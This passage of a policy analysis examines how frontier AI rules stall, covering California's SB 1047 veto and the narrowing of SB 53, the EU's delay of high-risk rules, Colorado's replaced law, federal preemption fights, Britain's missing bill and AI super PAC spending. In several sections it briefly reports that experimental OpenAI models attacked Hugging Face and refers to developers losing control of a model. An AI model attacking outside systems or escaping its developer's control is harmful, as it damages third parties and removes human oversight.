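A more direct method is a statute that requires companies to keep their public promises, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks. But Larkfield could leave its promise to use an external auditor out of its framework. Such a statute works better if it also specifies what companies must promise, as Illinois's law does with audits.

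The accord raises the possibility of writing its measures into law. Legislation could cover developers that have not signed, including Amazon and Microsoft, and replace "minimum internal standards" with a common standard and a penalty. The task force has some time to consider this. It adopted its charter on 15 October, and its 120 days run until mid-February 2027, according to the schedule in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks including "model control and accountability". Only Congress could turn the task force's conclusions into a federal statute with penalties.

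## How do AI rules stall between proposal and enforcement?

California's legislature voted to require outside audits two years before six companies promised in the White House accord to hire outside auditors, but the governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047. Other AI rules have stalled much later in the process. The European Union postponed one set six days before companies had to start following it.

### A veto in California

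SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol that included cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set standards for audits.

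The penalty for a first offence could have been up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing power to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If Larkfield, the invented developer, had spent $500 million on computing power, it could have owed up to $50 million the first time and $150 million the next. These penalties applied only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so skipping tests might not have been enough to trigger them. But the attorney general could have asked a court to order Larkfield to change its conduct, a power SB 53 does not provide.

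The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had already softened it in August 2024 on industry's advice. He dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante, who followed the bill for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto, saying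 the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as the industry's global hub. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor had given up the country's most promising chance to put guardrails on AI development.

Newsom's point about size was fair, because very few models had passed 10^26 operations even by May 2026. But a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and reserves its heavier duties for large companies. It is hard to see why he would sign it if he vetoed SB 1047 mainly for leaving out smaller models. He may have cared more about how much each bill required. A rule that misses some dangerous models does less damage if it only requires documents than if it can block a release.

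### How SB 53 shrank

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener based SB 53 on some of the group's recommendations, then narrowed the bill in early September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed it. The changes were meant to "address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis, which lists them.

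| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue above which the heavier duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating which developers are covered | Attorney general could do so by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
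| Risk assessments for models used internally | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries go to the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Misleading statements about risk | Prohibited | Allowed if made in good faith and reasonable |
| Safety incidents | Some counted without any harm | Some of these count only if harm results |

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still wanted further concessions. They argued that a $1 million penalty was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and that a developer might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. They asked that developers get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also objected that the bill exempted small developers with dangerous models, much as Newsom had objected to SB 1047. Anthropic supported the bill, saying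 it would turn practices the company already followed into legal duties without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill.

The complaint about the 15-day deadline has some merit, but the law already lets developers amend a report as they learn more. A 60-day grace period would make more sense for a missing web page than for a skipped safety test. Under it, Larkfield could have released its model with the tests half done, finished them a month later and owed no penalty.

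The change to the definition of an incident may have mattered most. In the final text, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone is killed or injured. Without that condition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Less than a year after the amendments, OpenAI was asking legislators to widen the law.

SB 53 may have had to be weakened to become law. SB 1047 was much stronger but achieved nothing directly, while SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The concessions were not obviously needed to get the bill through the legislature, since the Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 and the Assembly committee had approved one 10 to 0. The governor was a more likely obstacle, and nobody can know whether he would have signed a bill with a $10 million penalty and audits from 2030.

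### Europe moves the date

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps control a medical device. These rules depend on what a system is for, not on whether it uses a frontier model, so they cover a simple program that ranks CVs as well as one built on OpenAI's latest model.

Most of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

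The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, strengthen Europe's competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden. EU leaders had been asking for this since 2024, when they called for a "simplification revolution". The regulation itself gives more practical reasons, namely that the technical standards on how companies should comply and the national authorities were both late. Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which was chairing the Council of the EU, also mentioned legal certainty in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service.

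The Parliament backed the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission originally wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. That was probably wise, because companies help to write technical standards, and a start date that depends on the standards gives some of them a reason not to hurry.

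The delay will also affect which systems must comply after the new deadlines pass. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Postponing the rules by 16 months extends this exemption to systems launched during those months. A firm that launches hiring software in November 2027, for example, could sell it unchanged for years without meeting the rules.

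The regulation weakened parts of the AI Act, but it also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and gave the AI Office more power over AI systems. Legislators did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the Commission's powers over frontier developers began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

### Eight contact points out of 27

Governments themselves caused the shortage of national authorities that helped to justify the postponement. Each member state had to designate authorities by 2 August 2025, including one to serve as its single point of contact. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The list is a rough measure, because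 a government might have chosen an authority but not yet completed the formalities.

No lobby seems to have sought this delay. In *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, Bertuzzi (2026) described governments that lacked capacity and were trying to coordinate regulators with different structures and approaches. The European Commission had warned that it could take formal action against countries that missed the deadline, but the EU instead gave companies more time, partly because the governments were late.

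The delay was reasonable for the companies. Some high-risk products need approval from an independent body before they go on sale, and a manufacturer cannot get that approval if its government has not set up the system for appointing such bodies. But the delay sets an awkward precedent, because a government that dislikes a rule can help postpone it by doing nothing.

OpenAI and other frontier developers gain little directly when a country has not named an enforcement authority, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office's small staff is what weakens enforcement of those rules.

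### Colorado's law never took effect

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it was not specific to frontier models. Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to revise it the day he signed it, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Many technology companies worried about the cost of complying. *Colorado Act Legislation*, a note from the law firm Taft, reports concern in the industry that companies would avoid doing business in the state.

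Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to challenge the Colorado AI Act, arguing that the law unconstitutionally forced developers to build the state's preferred viewpoints into their products (Privacy World, *Colorado AI Act*). On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, both by compelling developers to discriminate and by letting them do so to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). It acted through a task force that President Trump had ordered it to create in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

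Three days later a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the pause and filed the request jointly with xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). LexBlog adds that he did so because legislators were about to rewrite the law. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether the law was constitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes this as a court blocking enforcement, which is true but could mislead readers who don't know the attorney general agreed. The order was broad enough to prevent him from even opening an investigation.

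Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued. The new law relies mainly on telling people when AI is involved in a decision, and takes effect in January 2027. His office said the law would "keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organisation that opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws, noted that the new law removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which might leave the court with little to decide.

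The lawsuit probably sped up this result more than it caused it. Governor Polis had wanted changes for two years and publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. If he and the legislature had been determined to defend the original law, xAI would have had to persuade a judge that it was unconstitutional.

### A lawsuit that could reach frontier laws

An earlier xAI lawsuit, against California, may matter more for frontier developers. It challenges AB 2013, a state law that has required developers since 1 January 2026 to publish a general summary of the data used to train their AI systems. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) sets out the company's two main arguments.

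**Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and courts can treat trade secrets as property. xAI says California's law would force it to give away valuable secrets about its data. To succeed, it has to show that the law requires enough detail to reveal them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, and OpenAI's is particularly general. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to explain why its summary would have to reveal more.

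The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, but courts usually allow rules that require companies to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information", as many safety and financial rules do. xAI wants the courts to limit this exception to rules that prevent deceptive advertising, or to rules about speech that proposes a sale.

Sokhansanj thinks xAI faces significant hurdles on both arguments. But if the second argument succeeded, it could threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which consist largely of required disclosures. The trade-secret argument is less dangerous to SB 53 because developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish.

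A lawsuit like this can also weaken a law without overturning it. AB 2013 is easier to defend if California demands less detail, so the attorney general has some reason to accept sparse summaries while the case continues.

### A federal law that would override the states

Congress can stop state rules all at once through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Some Republicans tried to do this with few federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and by that November Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

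The Great American AI Act offered the states more in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors licensed through CAISI, who would check them twice a year. A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If Larkfield released its model four weeks before finishing its tests, it could owe up to $28 million, far more than under SB 53 but well below the $200 million it would lose by waiting.

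In exchange, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Obernolte wanted a single clear framework that would promote innovation and keep the United States ahead in AI. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could carry out the requirements in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws better than the states could, and said that state attorneys general could still enforce them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, called it a "generational mistake". The industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but thought the audits were too aggressive.

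In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written. He liked most of it, however, and thought it contained the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced. In his view, its great strength was that it would let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. Under SB 53, he pointed out, xAI could comply by publishing a cursory framework, and California had no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks and make rules about auditors' conflicts of interest. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, which Bullock expected to reward auditors who caused the least trouble.

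Bullock thought the harm from the preemption would outweigh this benefit, for two reasons. The first was that it would reach much further than the three frontier laws. No existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it, but Bullock expected them to look at what a state law does and not only at how legislators worded it. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, whose operations federal law controlled. Similarly, a state might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a company could comply only by training the model differently, a court might decide that the state was regulating development.

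The other reason, which Bullock considered more important, was that preemption would block laws that states had not yet passed. He saw the existing state laws as a foundation, and expected states to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so preemption might leave the country stuck for years with whatever Congress had agreed to in 2026.

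This second reason depends on a prediction about what states would have done with three more years. California and New York both weakened their bills before passing them, and CSIS found the same tendency in state bills generally, so the extra time might have brought only a few more disclosure laws. But Illinois has since required audits, and the attack on Hugging Face gave legislators a reason to go further. Bullock would have accepted a narrower trade in which Congress displaced only the state frontier laws it was replacing.

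The sponsors had published the draft to invite such criticism. On 23 July, House members introduced a separate bill on audits and transparency reports that drew on the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By December, Trahan's revised version would no longer override stronger state laws (Hashim and colleagues). Congress had still not passed any frontier AI law, and the state laws remained in place.

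### Britain's missing bill

The United Kingdom has gone the longest without producing a draft law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning, it repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

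In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a UK government struggling to decide how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should address. The same month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised greater safeguards and called frontier AI a question of both national security and "democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*).

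The government also tried a less conspicuous route in mid-October, when it proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought the clause would give ministers very broad discretion. If Parliament passes it, Britain could, without debating a frontier AI bill, gain inspection powers that California lacks. But the clause would not, by itself, set out what developers must do to make their models safe.

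A committee of MPs wanted much more. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's approach, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity.

Less than three weeks later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law. He told the BBC that no one country could pass such a law, and that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His first point is hard to accept as it stands, because California, a single US state, has had a frontier AI law for almost a year.

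His worry about access is more serious. Britain is a much smaller market than the European Union, and an American developer might delay releasing a model there if the rules were burdensome. But having no frontier AI law has not guaranteed Britain access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers.

### When is delay justified?

The case for delay is strongest when companies can't yet do what a rule requires. The EU's high-risk rules came close to this. Without technical standards or approval bodies, thousands of companies, many of them small, would have had to guess what counted as compliance and perhaps pay to redo the work later. Enforcing the rules anyway might have driven some useful products off the market without making the others much safer.

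Even so, missing standards do not always require a delay. The EU did not have finished standards for general-purpose models either, but it kept to the timetable by relying on the code of practice, which it published three weeks before the duties began. This was easier because only a few large companies develop such models, though every frontier AI law also covers only a few large companies.

Costs to small firms are a better argument against Colorado's law than against SB 1047. Many small employers use hiring software, whereas a company that can spend $100 million training one model can afford a safety protocol. Small firms could still have suffered indirectly if SB 1047 had discouraged developers from releasing models for others to build on.

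Unclear duties are a good reason to wait if somebody uses the time to clarify them. California did so fairly quickly, with an expert report nine months after the veto of SB 1047 and a new law, SB 53, three months after that. But SB 53 did not settle what counts as an unreasonable risk, one of the hardest questions SB 1047 had raised, and instead lets each developer choose its own thresholds. Colorado likewise made its law easier to follow partly by removing duties.

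Delay can also do harm, depending on what happens in the meantime. SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training began, so it might have covered the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can say whether it would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI might have written a protocol that looked adequate and still made the same mistakes.

### What the stalled rules have in common

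Companies or business groups opposed most of these rules, but they rarely stopped one without help from officials who already had doubts. Newsom vetoed a bill that his own party's legislators had passed, Polis had criticised Colorado's law from the start, and the Commission proposed postponing rules it had drafted. Even xAI's apparent victory in Colorado came with the attorney general's consent. Supporters of a rule may therefore need to worry as much about the officials responsible for it as about its opponents.

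The delays set regulation back by different amounts. The EU changed the date of its high-risk rules but kept most of the content, so companies still have to prepare for them. Colorado and California replaced their original plans with narrower ones. Britain has no text for companies to prepare for, and its government can change its mind without repealing anything.

The longest formal postponements, in the EU and Colorado, are a limited guide to frontier AI laws. They involved rules about how organisations use AI, which affect far more businesses than frontier laws do and so create more opponents. Enacted frontier laws have mostly kept to their timetables. California's SB 53 took effect on the planned date, as did the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Supporters of the state frontier laws had made most of their concessions earlier, while the bills were still in the legislatures.

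These cases don't show how often AI rules stall, because they were selected for having stalled. Estimating a rate would require following every AI rule proposed in a given period, including those that passed easily. That rate would then have to be compared with the rate for other kinds of legislation. Most bills in most legislatures fail, so a high rate would not by itself show that AI companies are unusually good at stopping bills.

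## Does public pressure get enforceable AI rules passed?

Newsom, Polis and the European Commission each chose to veto, replace or postpone an AI rule. Campaigners try to change choices like these by making it politically risky for officials to give way to industry. In the United States, opponents of federal preemption have defeated it several times. Campaigners have had less success getting strong new rules passed, which is harder because opponents can stop a bill at any stage of the legislative process.

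### Why a small group can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. A self-interested member therefore contributes only if

F × V > C

V is the contribution's value to the whole group, F is the fraction of that value the contributing member receives, and C is what the member gives up to contribute. In a small group, F can be large enough for one member to make the whole contribution alone. In a very large group, F is close to zero.

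Suppose a bill would cost Larkfield, the invented developer, $200 million. If $10 million of lobbying would cut the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, the lobbying is worth $20 million to Larkfield, and it will spend the money. Suppose the bill would also spare 330 million Americans $10 billion of expected harm. That is 50 times Larkfield's loss, but only about $30 per person. Someone who raised the bill's chances by one in a million with an evening of phone calls would have an expected gain of a small fraction of a cent.

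In a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed changes to US policy, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on whether a change happened, once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to tell which group's opinion affected policy.

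Frontier AI fits Olson's theory only partly. He accepted that the theory explained charitable and ideological causes less well, and many people who campaign on AI seem to do so because they think the danger is real. Wealthy donors also pay for much of their work, so the campaigners are less scattered than the public they hope to protect. Developers also disagree with each other. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53, while industry associations fought it.

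### What "sustained" adds

Another economist, Anthony Downs, described how public attention rises and fades in his essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people demand a quick solution. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines as some people get discouraged and others get bored. After that, the problem receives only brief bursts of attention.

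Downs thought this was most likely when most people don't suffer from the problem themselves and many benefit from its cause. Both seem true of frontier AI. Few people have knowingly been harmed by a frontier model, and a great many use one.

A month of public anger can affect a vote held that month, but getting an enforceable rule takes much longer. SB 53's sponsors lost the independent audits and the $10 million penalty in the last few weeks before it passed. After a law passes, somebody has to write detailed rules and pay for investigators, and opponents can try again. Supporters of preemption pushed for it in the summer of 2025, that autumn and in June 2026, so campaigners who stopped after their first win would have lost later.

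Downs noticed that agencies and programmes that governments create while the public is paying attention tend to outlast that attention and keep working on the problem. Campaigners therefore have a reason to care about bodies such as New York's new AI office, and not only about the size of fines.

### Who is pressing, and for what

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means it helps draft the text, finds witnesses and lobbies for votes. Encode, which began as a student movement, and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Other groups want much more than that law contains, and the industry has paid for opposition to such laws.

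| Group | What it wants | How it mainly works |
|---|---|---|
| Encode; Secure AI Project | Transparency, whistleblower protection and safety duties for frontier developers | Drafting and sponsoring state bills |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Binding federal standards; no broad preemption | Lobbying, coalition letters, advertising |
| Future of Life Institute | Strong regulation; a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support | Open letters, lobbying, research, grants |
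| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Briefing legislators one by one |
| PauseAI | An international pause in training the most powerful models | Protests and volunteers who contact officials |
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one national rulebook | Election spending |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Election spending |

Advocates of modest rules have had more success getting them into law. That doesn't mean they campaign better, since a disclosure law costs developers far less than a pause. Demands for a pause might also make a disclosure law look moderate, though nobody has shown that this happened with SB 53.

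Support from politicians does not guarantee a law either. More than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties have backed ControlAI's campaign, but the British government still has no frontier AI bill and rejected the idea of one in November.

### $79 million in the midterms

Leading the Future and Public First are networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

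Leading the Future's largest donors fit Olson's picture of a small group with a lot at stake. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. On the other side, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, including groups that don't have to disclose their donors.

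The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Bores (Public First); over $8.1 million against (Leading the Future) | Bores lost |
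| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (a Leading the Future arm and a pro-data-centre group) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | $857,426 for Scott Singer (Public First); $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | Ricketts won |

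Bores's defeat is weak evidence that writing an AI law hurts a legislator's chances of election. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Voters could have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

After the primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Backing candidates in safe seats can make a super PAC look more powerful than it is. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) showed this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they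 were the favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Money can influence legislators without deciding elections if they avoid a subject for fear of attracting spending against them. Win rates don't measure this effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future has more than $20 million left.

### How the moratorium lost 99 to 1

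The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on state AI laws on 22 May 2025, as a short provision in President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was there.

The Senate took up the bill under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little connection to the budget. In early June the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around that exclusion by making the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money for states, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the new money a "fig leaf".

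Opposition grew quickly that week. A group of 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove the provision. Greene said she would not destroy federalism for the development of "Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey also objected. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote against the moratorium in the *New York Times*. Later in June, 17 Republican governors came out against it.

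On 29 June Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. The revised moratorium would have lasted five years and spared some state laws that protected children and artists. Child-safety groups and conservative activists attacked the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cruz voting in favour.

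The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Democrats had 47 votes, so they needed only four Republicans. Once Blackburn had changed sides and the result was clear, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from voting for it, and Republican leaders wanted to get on with the tax bill.

Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face both came the year after this vote, so they can't explain it. The budget rules don't explain it well either, since the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets them, eventually allowed a version of the moratorium to stay in the bill. A better rival explanation is that state officials were defending their own power. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators are small, organised groups with a lot to lose from preemption. So is the music industry in Blackburn's state of Tennessee, which wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of artists' voices.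 In Olson's terms, one set of concentrated interests may have beaten another.

The best evidence that campaigning had an effect is Blackburn's change of mind. Neither the law nor the budget changed between 29 and 30 June, but many people told her that the deal was bad. They were mostly activists and organisations she already knew, and the general public was hardly following the dispute. So pressure probably affected the outcome, but it came from organised allies of a few undecided senators and would have been much weaker without the state officials.

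After that victory, Republicans tried to use the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws, but gave up in December 2025 (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework. States kept legislating throughout, as CSIS notes. By May, when Illinois's legislature passed its frontier bill, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* was arguing that opponents of regulation had hurt their own cause by preventing federal action.

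### Why did preemption drop out of the federal bills?

None of the three main frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws. A draft of the Great American AI Act from six months earlier would have blocked some of those laws for three years. Campaigners had fought that provision, but many other developments in those six months may also have contributed to the change.

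| Date in 2026 | Event | Preemption of stronger state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and withholds it from the public | |
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish the Great American AI Act draft | Yes, for three years |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | |
| Mid-September | Reuters reports on a draft from Senate negotiators | Yes |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress | |
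| 4 December | Three main proposals are before Congress | No |

Mythos seems to have made preemption more likely at first. Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill with preemption, according to a commentary from LawAI, the institute where Charlie Bullock works. Lori Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her to support one. An alarming new model can convince a legislator that the country needs a federal law quickly, and Republicans would not support one without preemption. Mythos may be the reason there was a serious bill at all, but it doesn't easily explain why preemption disappeared from it.

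The Hugging Face attack affected Congress. In September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and demanded a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also credits current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees, who had gone public that month with fears about their companies' products. He points out that crises are now the most common reason for the two parties to work together, as they did after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

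But the Senate draft, which appeared eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, would still have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so the attack alone did not remove preemption. The attack also did not prompt the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced that bill on 23 July, only two days after the disclosure (Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

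The election is a more plausible cause. Jung (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. After 3 November, Democrats had less reason to make large concessions for a deal, because they would control both chambers from January. Democrats also wrote or led most of the December proposals, which partly explains the lack of preemption.

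Campaigning probably had some effect on Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against preemption in her home state and led the coalition that lobbied Senate leaders in September. Her revised bill then gave the group much of what it wanted. The timing is just as consistent with the election having influenced her, however. An interview or a memo from her office explaining the change would be better evidence than the timing.

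Elections are also a form of public pressure. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about AI data centres helped Democrats win key races. But people also voted on prices, immigration and the president, and voters who oppose a data centre may not support California's right to regulate frontier models.

Preemption could easily return. Republicans still hold the White House, and President Trump will probably only sign a bill that includes something they want. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation. The House then left for a six-week recess without voting on any of the AI bills. Two alarming events and months of campaigning had led to changes in the bills, but none had become law.

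The political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) suggests that new rules may depend on both events and campaigners. He found that Congress discussed ways of preventing damage more after earthquakes than after hurricanes, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready. If AI is similar, an incident creates an opportunity, and the outcome depends on who has a bill ready.

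### What people tell pollsters

Polls consistently find that most Americans want AI regulated. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if it meant developing AI capabilities more slowly, or developing AI capabilities as quickly as possible, even if it meant reducing those rules. Eighty percent chose maintaining the rules, 9% chose faster development, and the rest were unsure. This question is better than most because it includes a downside to regulation, although it doesn't specify how large the downside would be or who would bear it.

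The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults in August 2024 whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% said not far enough, and 21% said too far. The gap is smaller than in Gallup's poll, perhaps because Pew's question did not mention safety.

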